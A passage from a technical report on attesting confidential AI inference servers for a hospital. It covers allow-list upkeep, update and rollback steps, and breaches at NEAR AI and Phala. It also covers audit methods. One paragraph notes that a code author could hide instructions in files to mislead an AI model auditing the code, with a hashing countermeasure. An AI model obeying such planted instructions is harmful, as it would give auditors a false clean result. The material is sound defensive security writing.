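| Tool transcript | Hash of the agent's tool calls and their number | That a saved transcript is complete |
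| Build provenance | Build service, SLSA level and a digest | That the software came from an approved builder |
| Appraisal | The verifier's result and policy | That it trusts this verifier |

The weights digest is useful only if measured code calculated it from the weights it loaded. If the code copied the digest from a settings file, the record could have a valid signature and still name the wrong model. The sample has no separate field for launch arguments or the chat template, so the runtime measurement or the policy hash would have to cover them.

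The sample also contains a smaller error. Its field for the reference manifest's address points to AMD's chip certificate service, so a verifier that followed the address would get an endorsement of the chip's signing key instead of an expected launch measurement.

### Cohere's plan to open its serving stack

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment on an AMD or Intel confidential VM with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* says these vaults can run Cohere's own models or open ones such as Gemma and Qwen. A proxy on the customer's side checks the attestation before it sends a prompt, and every response comes with an attestation certificate.

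Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a read-only root disk, a container policy that limits what can run, and measurements of the firmware, kernel and inference workload. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the build pipeline, container policy and container images as open-source. But *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to release the full serving stack, which would let auditors check that it doesn't log or leak data. Before relying on the documentation, the hospital should confirm that it can get the source code for the exact images in its vault.

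Cohere's list of trusted components doesn't mention weight files. The measured images or policy may include a hash of the weights, but a customer who wants to know which model answered should ask where that hash is.

Intel Trust Authority holds the registered expected measurements and compares each VM with the configuration Cohere, Intel and NVIDIA have approved. A positive result means the VM matches their list, so the hospital's client should also compare the reported measurements with its own list. The hospital shouldn't rely on the status display in Cohere's app, since Cohere warns that the display isn't tied to the customer's actual connection.

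### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can also show which model produced an answer. The developer publishes a value that commits it to one set of weights. For each answer, the server produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the calculation correctly with those weights. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and the user can check it without trusting the server's hardware.

The obstacle is that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from MIRI, an AI safety research institute. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares published timings and finds one usable ratio, from a small neural network for which proving took 75 times as long as inference. At that rate, a summary that takes 10 seconds to generate would need another 12.5 minutes for its proof, though the ratio may not hold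 for a language model.

These proofs also don't keep the prompt secret from the server that creates them, because that server has to run the model on it. A faster method would let the hospital confirm which weights produced a summary, but the hospital would still need a confidential machine to protect the patient's record.

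## Keeping the allow-list current across a fleet

The hospital's policy now covers everything from processor firmware to the chat template, and much of it will be out of date within weeks. Each update to an item pinned by hash requires approving a new value and withdrawing the old one on every server the company runs.

### A year of releases

The inference engine changes most often. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, calls vLLM the most widely used open-source inference engine and says its developers have aimed for a release every two weeks since November 2025. Release dates from vLLM (2026) and the version total in ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* together give 33 releases in just under a year. SGLang (2026) lists 31 over a full year, excluding release candidates.

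NVIDIA dates GPU driver 580.105.08 to 6 November 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and 580.167.08 to 15 June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It lists five other Linux drivers in the same series between those two, which makes seven in about seven months.

| Software | Releases | Period | Average gap | Value that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 33 | 1 November 2025 to 25 October 2026 | 11 days | Container digest |
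| SGLang | 31 | 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2026 | 12 days | Container digest |
| NVIDIA driver, 580 series | 7 | 6 November 2025 to 15 June 2026 | 5 weeks | Guest image's measurement and GPU driver manifest |
| Base operating system image | About 12 a year | Depends on the company | 1 month | Guest image's measurement |

The last row is an assumption. A Linux distribution updates its packages continually, so the number of new images depends on how often the company rebuilds. Meta rebuilds WhatsApp's base image weekly.

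Installing any release in the table would change at least one measured value. A company that used vLLM and installed every release would send the hospital about 33 engine, 10 driver and 12 base-image updates a year, or more than one a week. It could send fewer by installing new drivers only when it rebuilds the base image.

The releases are also unevenly spaced. SGLang published six versions in the first 17 days of November 2025, and 12 of its 31 releases were "post" versions, which normally correct the release before them.

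A measured value can change even when the company has changed nothing. Luu describes tests that passed on Monday and crashed on Wednesday because the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library it uses. The project now pins every dependency, including indirect ones. The company has to do the same, or the hospital will keep getting new hashes that nobody can explain.

### 144 combinations

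Suppose several updates are in progress at once on AMD machines with kernel hashing. The fleet has two guest firmwares, three images and four machine sizes, which give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 launch measurements. Across its GPUs, the fleet has three driver versions and two VBIOS versions, which give 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. A complete server can therefore be in any of 24 × 6 = 144 states.

| What the hospital lists | Entries | States accepted |
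|---|---|---|
| Every complete state | 144 | 144, or fewer if the hospital leaves some out |
| Launch measurements and GPU pairs | 24 + 6 = 30 | 144 |
| Launch measurements, drivers and VBIOS versions | 24 + 3 + 2 = 29 | 144 |
| Launch measurements that each name their driver, and VBIOS versions | 24 + 2 = 26 | 48 |

Listing the parts separately is much less work, but it accepts every pairing, including untested ones. The second method at least lets the hospital remove a single bad pair, such as a driver that won't start with an older VBIOS.

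The fourth method works when the driver is part of the measured image, as it should be. In that case, it is stricter and also has the shortest list. Each image contains one driver, so only 24 × 2 = 48 of the states can occur on a healthy server. The other 96 combine one image's launch measurement with another image's driver. The hospital should refuse a server in one of those states, because it has loaded GPU firmware that its own image doesn't contain.

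The number of launch measurements an update adds depends on which part changes. A new image adds 2 × 4 = 8, and a third guest firmware would add 3 × 4 = 12. A program can calculate all of them, so the auditor only has to approve the new image or firmware.

### An update in six steps

1. *Build and review.* The company builds the new version. The hospital's auditor examines the changes and calculates the new values.
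2. *Publish.* The hospital adds the new values to its signed list and leaves the old ones there.
3. *Fetch.* Every verifier downloads the new list.
4. *Move.* The company starts servers with the new version, a few at a time.
5. *Drain.* The old servers stop taking new requests, finish the ones they have and shut down.
6. *Withdraw.* The hospital removes the old values from the list.

| Steps in the wrong order | What goes wrong |
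|---|---|
| Publish before review | Verifiers accept a build that nobody has examined, and may go on accepting it after the auditor rejects it |
| Fetch before publishing | Verifiers download the old list again and refuse the new servers until their next download |
| Move before verifiers fetch | Verifiers refuse good servers, and users lose access |
| Drain before moving | Too few servers are left, or none if the new version fails to start |
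| Withdraw before draining | Verifiers refuse servers that are still in use, and an old server that restarts can't get its keys |

Swapping two steps that aren't neighbours also reverses at least one of these pairs, so it causes the same kinds of failure. Most of these failures are outages, which people notice. Publishing before the review is more dangerous because everything seems to work. Forgetting the last step is dangerous for the same reason, and it leaves the old build acceptable indefinitely.

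The auditor can't read everything in step 1, because vLLM merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, an average of 64 a day. A realistic review concentrates on request handling, logging, network connections, administrative routes and the list of dependencies. Signed build records, known as provenance, are little help because neither vLLM 0.33.0 nor SGLang 1.0.0 came with them on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

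Public records of a release can also disagree temporarily. In the forum thread *What happened to 0.23.0 release?*, a user found vLLM 0.23.0 on PyPI although its release notes had disappeared from GitHub, and worried about a supply-chain attack. A reply described this as a normal part of the project's release process. The hospital shouldn't approve a version in that state, because an attacker who had stolen only the PyPI account would leave similar traces. Waiting until the package, the source tag and the release notes all agree would usually cause little disruption.

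In step 4, a company with 40 servers might move 1, then 4, then 15, then the last 20. The first group should include every type of hardware in the fleet. Luu reports that vLLM 0.20.0 broke one model on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs only when it ran across several of them, and slowed another model on a different Blackwell system. A trial on a single H100 would have missed both problems.

That release also suggests how long to keep the old values. Version 0.20.0 came out on 27 April 2026, and the two emergency patches followed 6 and 13 days later. If the previous build had stayed acceptable for two weeks, the company could have gone back to it during that time. If the old build has a security flaw, the hospital should shorten that period or allow no return at all.

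### Emergency fixes

Few security fixes justify an outage. ecosyste.ms lists dozens of advisories for vLLM, and many describe ways to crash the server or exhaust its memory. The host can already stop the server, so the ordinary six steps are fast enough for those. Other advisories describe flaws that put patient records at risk. One flaw leaks data between users, and another lets a deployment with pinned versions load unpinned code and weights. For flaws like these, the hospital should withdraw the old value first and accept the outage until the corrected servers are ready.

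Rolling back to an older version may not help. One of the crash advisories covers every version from 0.7.3, released in February 2025, until 0.31.0. If a flaw that old exposed records, none of the builds the hospital had kept for rollback would be safe.

Severity scores also need interpretation. In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an operator asked NVIDIA whether the patch was mandatory for a May 2026 driver flaw scored 8.8 out of 10, since an attacker needs local access and the operator's servers have no outside network connection. For a driver inside a confidential VM, local access would usually mean running code in that VM. The hospital should therefore ask whether a malicious request could take over the inference engine and then reach the driver. An isolated network wouldn't prevent that if the request came from a user on that network.

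The vulnerable version also stays acceptable after the hospital withdraws it, because some verifiers still have the old list. If W is the time of withdrawal and L is how long a signed list stays valid, then

last possible acceptance = W + L

Suppose a flaw becomes public on Monday at 09:00 and the hospital withdraws the build at 15:00. If lists last 24 hours, a verifier may accept the vulnerable build until 15:00 on Tuesday, 30 hours after disclosure. If they last seven days, it may accept the build until 174 hours after disclosure. The hospital has to assume that a list stays in use for its full lifetime, even if verifiers normally refresh every hour, because an attacker who controls the network can block the download. If the list never expires, a verifier cut off this way could accept the build indefinitely.

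With a short lifetime, a verifier's list is more likely to expire before it can get a new one, and the verifier will then refuse every server. If the hospital signs a new list every 3 hours and each one lasts 24, verifiers that keep up can continue accepting servers for at least 21 hours after the list server goes down. A site without a network connection needs lists that last for weeks, or staff who carry in a new one by hand after every emergency.

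Open connections add to the delay, because a client that checked a server on Monday morning may keep sending records all day without checking again. The hospital should make clients request new evidence at a fixed interval, perhaps hourly, and close existing connections when it withdraws a build in an emergency.

The auditor can work faster if the company applies the fix to the version the hospital has already approved. The review then covers a few changed lines instead of several hundred unrelated changes from the next full release.

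### Reducing the number of changes

A small, stable base image keeps the allow-list shorter. If the company put each of the year's 33 vLLM releases in the base image, the hospital would have to add 33 × 8 = 264 launch measurements. If the base instead measures each container before starting it, the hospital adds only 33 digests for the engine, and the launch measurements stay the same until the base changes. However, the launch measurement alone no longer identifies the engine. The hospital also depends on the base's measuring code, where a flaw could let an unlisted container run without changing the launch measurement.

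An auditor who serves many hospitals can review each release once and sign a list with an expiry date for all of them. Each hospital then no longer decides for itself whether to accept individual builds, and a mistake by the auditor affects every hospital at once.

Rules that set a minimum version or trust a signer can accept an update without a new allow-list entry. For GPU drivers, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which loads only drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. An old signed driver with a known flaw may still load, as with any rule based on signer identity. A minimum version would exclude that driver but would also accept future drivers without review.

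*A slower source of releases.* NVIDIA publishes its own vLLM container monthly, according to its *vLLM Release Notes*, so the hospital would have about 12 engines a year to approve instead of 33. But security fixes may take longer to arrive. NVIDIA's *SGLang Release 26.01* describes a container with SGLang 0.5.5.post2, which dates from 12 November 2025, and SGLang had published five newer versions by 1 January 2026. The company should ask whether NVIDIA has added any later security fixes to the older engine.

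A program can watch for new releases, rebuild them, calculate their reference values and propose a change to the allow-list for someone to approve. vLLM uses a similar process for faulty code changes, in which a bot looks for the change that caused a test failure and proposes undoing it, and a maintainer decides. The bot makes about 1.5 proposals a day and correctly identifies both the failure and its cause around 70% of the time.

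With that error rate, the maintainer's check matters. A program that calculates hashes should be right far more often, but a maintainer who has approved 50 correct proposals in a row may not read the next one. The proposal should therefore show what changed in the source, dependencies and settings, as well as the new hash.

For this hospital, the best combination is a small base with exact launch measurements, a separate list of container digests, minimum versions for processor and GPU firmware, and automatic proposals that two people approve.

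### Firmware that can't go back

The six steps assume that the company can return to the old version if the new one fails, which isn't always possible with firmware. For one GPU mode, NVIDIA recommends version 1.7.0 of its HGX Hopper firmware because version 1.6.0 may cause a GPU to lose its connection during startup. Version 1.8.0 doesn't allow a return to 1.7.0, so if it caused a similar fault, the company would have to wait for a newer version or use servers it hadn't updated yet.

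With such firmware, the hospital must approve the new values before the company updates any machine, since a refused machine can't go back to an approved state. The company should test the first machine for longer than usual and leave part of the fleet on the old version until the test ends. The old values have to stay on the list for those machines, unless the old version has a serious flaw.

### Hosts patched at different times

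The company may not control when the processor firmware changes. Google Cloud warns that updates to AMD's security processor can happen at any time, and a large cloud can't update all its hosts at once. Two VMs with the same image can therefore report different firmware versions on the same day. A VM that restarts on another host may also fail a check that it passed an hour earlier, even though nothing inside it has changed.

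Minimum versions handle this if the hospital raises them at the right time. If 30 of the 40 servers run on patched hosts, raising the minimum today would remove a quarter of the capacity. The hospital can instead record the versions in every report and raise the minimum once enough hosts are patched, with a deadline so that a few neglected hosts can't delay it forever. On Intel machines, all the hospital's verifiers also need to use the same update channel, or one may accept a server that another refuses.

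A policy can also treat hosts differently according to the flaws they still have. Intel gives two sample rules for the advisory numbers that apply to a platform. One accepts the platform only if every advisory is on an approved list. The other accepts it unless an advisory is on a forbidden list. They behave differently when Intel publishes a new advisory:

| Advisories that apply to the platform | Approved list: A, B | Forbidden list: C |
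|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | Accepted |
| A and C | Refused | Refused |
| A and D, where D is new | Refused | Accepted |

The forbidden list avoids a sudden outage, but it accepts hosts with flaw D until someone reads the advisory and updates the rule. The approved list is safer for patient records. Both rules accept a platform when the list of advisories is empty or missing, so the policy must also check the platform's status.

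### Old values and later audits

A withdrawn value should move to an archive that the verifier never uses for acceptance. If a researcher discovers next year that a build from March copied records, the hospital will need to know which servers ran it and which patients were affected. For each value, the archive should record the build it came from, who approved it, when the hospital accepted it, and when and why the hospital withdrew it. Without the reason, someone may later propose restoring a value without knowing that the build had a flaw.

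The hospital also has to keep the signed evidence from each session, the policy in force at the time, and the manifests and certificates it used. The evidence is needed because an archived hash shows only what the hospital was willing to accept, not what a particular server reported. The hospital should also archive the software itself so that an investigator can examine it. The three package files for vLLM 0.33.0 total 717 MB, so a year of 33 similar releases would need about 24 GB. Complete container images take more space, but the hospital needs only the versions it approved.

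### Signs that the process is failing

Maintenance problems often begin with an outage. Google Cloud reports a known fault in which GPU attestation fails with a mismatch at index 9. Only a full stop and start of the VM clears it, not a restart from inside the VM. Someone who has tried restarting from inside twice may conclude that the check is broken and tell the verifier to ignore index 9. As with the GPUs that failed because of repaired memory, the machine may be genuine, but a permanent exception would also let through a machine that an attacker has changed. On Google Cloud, the full stop and start may also install new guest firmware with a launch measurement that the hospital hasn't approved yet.

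If the hospital has to relax a check, the exception should list the affected machines, require two approvers and expire automatically after a day or two. A check that is still relaxed a month after the outage shows that nobody is responsible for restoring it.

Wildcard rules are another sign. An administrator who is tired of approving digests may accept any container whose name begins with "inference-server", or any launch measurement from the company's account. The hospital can test for such rules by submitting evidence from an unapproved image every week and raising an alarm if the verifier accepts it.

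If the company runs two versions of the engine at a time, the hospital's list should rarely have more than three or four engine digests. A list with 30 means the hospital has been adding values without withdrawing them.

A value copied from a running machine is the hardest problem to see, because in the list it looks exactly like a calculated one. Every entry should therefore link to the build, manifest or endorsement it came from, and a separate program should regularly recalculate the values from those files. The hospital should investigate any entry that the program can't reproduce, even if all the servers are working.

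## Why a matching measurement does not show that the code is safe

An attacker could still read patient records even if every entry on the hospital's allow-list were correct and current. A hash identifies a program, and it does this equally well for a flawed program and a sound one. When a server passes the check, it's easy to run together four separate claims:

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
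|---|---|---|
| The expected code loaded | A match between the signed evidence and the reference value | The expected code may be harmful |
| The code came from known source | An independent rebuild, or a signed record of an attested build | Nobody may have read the source |
| The source does what its authors say | Reading, testing, or a proof of a stated property | The authors may have promised too little |
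| Attackers can't exploit it | Nothing settles this, though reviews and tests make it more likely | Someone may find a flaw that reviewers missed |

A match is evidence only that the expected code loaded. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura credits this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble.

### An intruder inside an attested server

NEAR AI runs open models for its customers on Intel confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. In November 2026 an intruder ran code inside one of these servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a flaw in SGLang, the server's inference engine.

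The intruder needed a second fault. Since SGLang's administrative routes had no password, only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. According to Miller, a bug in the proxy let a request through between 6 and 8 November.

| What the intruder reached | Inside a confidential VM? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in progress on one inference server, including confidential ones | Yes | The intruder could have read them on 8 November |
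| An internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated | Not stated | The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users |
| 18 AI agents on an older system | No | The intruder took chat histories, settings and logs |
| Logs containing two customers' API keys | Not stated | NEAR AI revoked the keys |

NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It replaced its credentials, fixed SGLang on every inference server and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. NEAR AI wrote in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

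Two days after the breach, NEAR AI hadn't named the affected SGLang versions or said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI's confidential servers for one of its assistant's models, and NEAR AI hadn't said whether the affected server handled any of those chats.

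Volunteers nearly prevented this. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July, dozens in all. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy shielded them from outside requests. But it missed that one of the routes could run code, and it missed the bug in the proxy.

Attestation could not have revealed the problem. The intruder's code ran after the server had started, so the launch measurement stayed correct. The configuration file that NEAR AI had published lacked the password, and a client that pinned this exact configuration would have approved the open routes too.

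In May, Miller's public register of private inference services, *Is private inference real yet?*, had rated NEAR AI above Phala if the customer used a strict client. Its criteria included public records of configuration changes and the absence of debugging access. A service can meet all of those criteria and still have a flawed inference engine.

### Phala's developer mode

Phala's breach, which came to light the same month, had a different cause. The security company Dragos had sent about two million prompts containing unique links and credentials to AI providers, then watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers after Dragos's findings. According to Miller, one was apparently Phala, which offers AI inference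 only on confidential machines.

According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode that left the protection off, and the attack also depended on a breach of a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment. Miller argues that confidential computing should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. At NEAR AI, by contrast, the protection worked but the software inside it failed.

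In May, before the November breach, the register recorded that every Phala model checked on the RedPill service started from a developer image, which let the operator supply a key and log in to the machine as an administrator. Switching to the production image would have been enough to prevent this. It's unclear whether the breached server used the same setup.

A developer image has its own measurement, so a client that accepted only production images would have refused it. But a customer who goes through a reseller gets this protection only if someone along the way checks the measurement. The hospital should include a developer build among the unapproved images in its weekly test.

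### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

A server can also run the right code in the right mode and still take dangerous instructions from the host, because any data that the code reads after the measurement can change what it does. Auditors found 28 issues in WhatsApp's Private Processing before it launched, including eight high-severity ones. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that involved unmeasured data. Other audits and incident reports describe similar problems.

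| Input | Where it was a problem | What an attacker could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | WhatsApp | Make the server load extra code at startup | Meta restricts the permitted characters and rejects names known to be dangerous |
| ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system | WhatsApp | Invent a device that can read and write the VM's memory | A custom boot loader verifies the tables, and tampering now changes the measurement |
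| Disk headers, which specify how a disk is encrypted | dstack and seven other systems | Make the VM write its secrets to an unencrypted disk | The VM authenticates or checks the header first |
| Startup scripts | Phala's cloud service | Run a script inside another customer's VM | Phala checks who owns the VM before changing it |

Meta's fix depends partly on a list of dangerous environment variable names, which may be incomplete. dstack, the open-source software under both NEAR AI's and Phala's services, is stricter because its measured configuration lists every variable the VM may accept. But in Phala's developer setup, one permitted variable held the operator's login key. The measurement covered that variable's name but not its value, which the operator chose.

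LUKS2, the usual format for encrypted disks on Linux, names the cipher in a header on the disk, and one of the ciphers it accepts leaves data unchanged. Its designers wanted to protect disks at rest, for example in a stolen laptop, and didn't plan for an attacker who edits the disk and returns it. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) found that eight confidential computing systems would open a disk with an altered header and use it as if it were encrypted. Their measurements didn't cover the header, so they still matched the reference values when the header had been altered.

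The VM can add a cryptographic tag to the header with a key the host doesn't have, check each field against safe values, or include the header in its attested measurements. Trail of Bits recommends the tag where possible. In every case, the VM must first copy the header into protected memory so the host can't change it after the check.

In a separate incident in June 2026, an attacker replaced the scripts that run before the containers start on about 100 VMs belonging to Phala's customers, and copied secrets from those VMs. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that parts of its cloud service changed a VM without checking that the requester owned it. Phala says the attestation chain was unaffected.

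That is true, but customers needed to check the right value. According to zkSecurity, a security company that audited dstack in 2025, the system hashes each application's configuration, including this script, and extends RTMR3 with the result. A client that pinned the hash would have detected the new script, but one that checked only the application's identifier would not, because the identifier stays the same after an update. The altered VMs still received their keys.

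A matching measurement can also come from an old report. WhatsApp's attestation reports originally contained no random number from the client. An attacker who broke into one VM could have saved its report and connection keys, then impersonated it indefinitely from another machine. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.

Such gaps are common in AI services. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six confidential inference systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. Verification could succeed even when the wrong model was running, the generation settings were unchecked, or nothing showed that the processor and GPU had worked on the same request.

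### How a reviewer can look for gaps

Miller's *Auditing a project* is a set of audit instructions for people or AI agents. Combined with the lessons from the WhatsApp and dstack audits, it suggests this procedure:

1. Find the service's exact promise, such as "nobody but the user can read a prompt". If the operator hasn't stated one, report that first.
2. Turn the promise into statements that a test could disprove. One might be that a prompt leaves the VM only inside the encrypted reply.
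3. List everything the code reads, including requests, settings, disks, hardware tables, downloads and the time. For each item, note who controls it and which measurement covers it.
4. For each item without a measurement, assume the host will choose the worst possible value, and read the code that handles it. For each measured item, check whether it lets someone else supply a value later.
5. Run a local copy and try to break each statement. Send malformed and simultaneous requests, supply a false time, edit the stored files, and restart the program halfway through a task.
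6. Get fresh evidence from the live service and confirm that it is running the reviewed version in production mode.
7. Sign a report that names the exact source version, the tests, the findings and everything left unexamined.

Step 3 takes the most patience. When a dstack VM starts, it reads five files from a folder on the host. Based on zkSecurity's description of the 2025 version, a reviewer might begin with this table:

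| File | Does RTMR3 cover it? | What the reviewer should check next |
|---|---|---|
| Application configuration | Yes, through its hash | Whether the startup script or the permitted variables let someone in |
| Instance information | Yes, for the application and instance identifiers | Whether any decision depends on the identifier alone |
| System settings, such as the key service's address | Not among the listed entries | Whether the VM authenticates the key service before trusting it |
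| Encrypted environment variables | Only the permitted names, through the application configuration | Who can write the values |
| The application's own settings file | Not among the listed entries | What the application does with it |

A "no" in the middle column isn't always a flaw. For example, the host may choose the key service's address as long as the VM refuses any service that can't prove its identity. Encrypting the environment variables stops the host from reading them, but it doesn't show who wrote them, because anyone can encrypt a value with the public key.

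The reviewer should report an open administrative route as a fault even when another program currently blocks access to it. teemoon had recorded the right facts about NEAR AI by September. If the company had set a password then, the bug in its proxy wouldn't have been enough to gain access.

### What each remedy proves

| Remedy | What it proves | Whom the hospital must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source audit tied to a digest | Particular reviewers examined this version and reported these findings | The reviewers |
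| Continuing review | Someone has examined each new release | The reviewers, and whoever acts on their warnings |
| Smaller trusted code | Nothing by itself, but it makes the other remedies more practical | The authors of the code that remains |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds in every case the proof covers | The proof's assumptions and tools, and the hardware |
| Attestable audit | Named tools gave certain results on the source of the running build | The hardware maker and the authors of the build and audit tools |

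A source audit covers only what experts examined at one point in time. Two zkSecurity consultants examined parts of dstack for under three weeks, and their report names the exact versions they reviewed. Phala's summary lists 12 findings, the most serious of which was that the guest firmware trusted the host's virtual machine software. Phala has since changed that configuration.

The audit's scope included disk encryption, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054* (2025) records a disk-header flaw published about three months later. The flaw affected dstack versions before 0.5.4, including 0.5.3, in which Phala had addressed the audit's findings.

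More reviewers don't always catch a flaw. Venice, which resells confidential inference, encrypts each answer with a key that travels in a field outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites that field, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews of this code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

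Continuing review of dstack has turned up more problems. In January 2026 an outside researcher found further flaws in the part that verifies attestation, according to Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026). Phala fixed them by February. Repeated checks of live services also catch changes that no source audit could. Miller's register describes a client that compares the model's name with the one the user requested. In May the client detected a service answering with a Qwen model when the user had asked for DeepSeek.

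Continuing review is expensive, though, because inference engines change quickly. Volunteers currently do much of this work. Miller knows of no professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice other than zkSecurity's, and of no provider whose bug bounty covers its private inference.

Trusted code is easier to review when there is less of it. Miller's instructions divide a service into a shared base and a small program written for one purpose. Reviewers examine the base once, and each new program can then be short enough to read completely. An inference server is harder to shrink, but the company can leave out the routes, file formats and features that the hospital doesn't use. NEAR AI's intruder got in through a function that ordinary users never needed. However, a fault in a shared base affects every service built on it.

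*Formal verification.* A mathematical proof can cover cases that no tester would think to try. Kang's December 2026 work, called Confine, applies this to promises that a provider won't keep users' data. It has two designs:

- *Verity* is an inference service written so that its developers could verify it. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The proof shows that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted connection of the client who asked. It also covers how the service reuses private memory.
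- *Bastion* starts from an existing program, llama2.c, without changing it. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. This holds for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout.

The memory property in Verity addresses a problem that ordinary memory safety doesn't. An engine keeps intermediate results in a cache while it writes an answer. If it reads entries left over from one patient's record while answering a question about another patient, the first patient's data can affect the second answer, even though every memory access was valid.

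These proofs rule out whole classes of failure, but only for the property they prove. Bastion's guarantee about files and output wouldn't stop someone from inferring parts of a prompt from how long each word takes to appear. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) raises this risk for language models in protected environments. Both designs also handle models far smaller than 500 GB, and neither covers SGLang or vLLM. For now, the hospital could use a verified program for a narrow task such as removing names from records.

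*Attestable audit.* Imamura's October 2026 proposal is for software whose owner won't show the source to outsiders. An open-source auditing program runs inside a confidential machine, examines the private code with named tools, and gets the hardware to sign the results. A second signed record, from an attestable build, links the same source to the finished program. With invented two-digit hashes, the hospital would compare:

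| Record | Source | Build settings | Measurement | Audit result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build record | 3f | a2 | 9c | |
| Audit record | 3f | a2 | | No findings |
| Running server | | | 9c | |

The two records show the same source and build settings, and the server's measurement matches the build. If the company had submitted a different, harmless program for the audit, the source hashes would differ. The hospital never sees the code, but it needs to rebuild or inspect the auditing program and the builder.

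The company can run many audits and show the hospital only the favourable ones, so the hospital's policy should name the tools and settings it requires. The hospital also has to know what each result means. "No findings" from a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, means only that nothing failed during that run. The audit may also miss libraries that the program loads from its environment at run time. An audit confined to SGLang's source would have missed the absent password, because the fault was in NEAR AI's configuration.

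Imamura's prototype checks a Python script's syntax, runs one security scanner inside an SGX enclave and produces the signed result. It doesn't carry out the full comparison with a build record and a running server.

An AI model could audit the code more deeply than a scanner does. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposed having a public model check private code during attestation, and called the result a "soft guarantee". The code's author could try to mislead the model by hiding instructions in the files. In *Agentic Witnessing*, the audit's record begins with a hash of the files, so the author must plant any such instructions before the audit starts and can't adapt them to the model's questions.

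### The case for exact identity

Defenders of attestation can accept all of this and reply that an audit is of little use unless the hospital can confirm that the server runs the audited code. An auditor may study a program for months, but if the company can run a different one, the hospital can't rely on the report to judge whether its patients' records are safe. A matching measurement connects the audit to the server by showing that the code that loaded is the code that was audited.

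Ordinary inference services lack that link. Kang cites a disclosure by the software company Notion that its provider Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract forbidding it. A contract gives a customer no way to check which code is handling its data. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems at WhatsApp came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, not from fundamental flaws in confidential computing. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving its reasons.

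NEAR AI's case partly supports the defenders. Because NEAR AI published its code and configuration, outsiders could review each image, and clients could recognise the corrected build when it arrived. But anyone could also see the unprotected routes in the published material for three months, and nobody made NEAR AI close them.

The reply is right about what exact identity makes possible, but it assumes that a competent audit exists and that someone acts on it. The hospital should therefore attach an audit report to every digest on its allow-list and note what the auditors didn't examine. Without a report, the hospital knows only that the company hasn't changed the code, which isn't enough reason to send it patient records.
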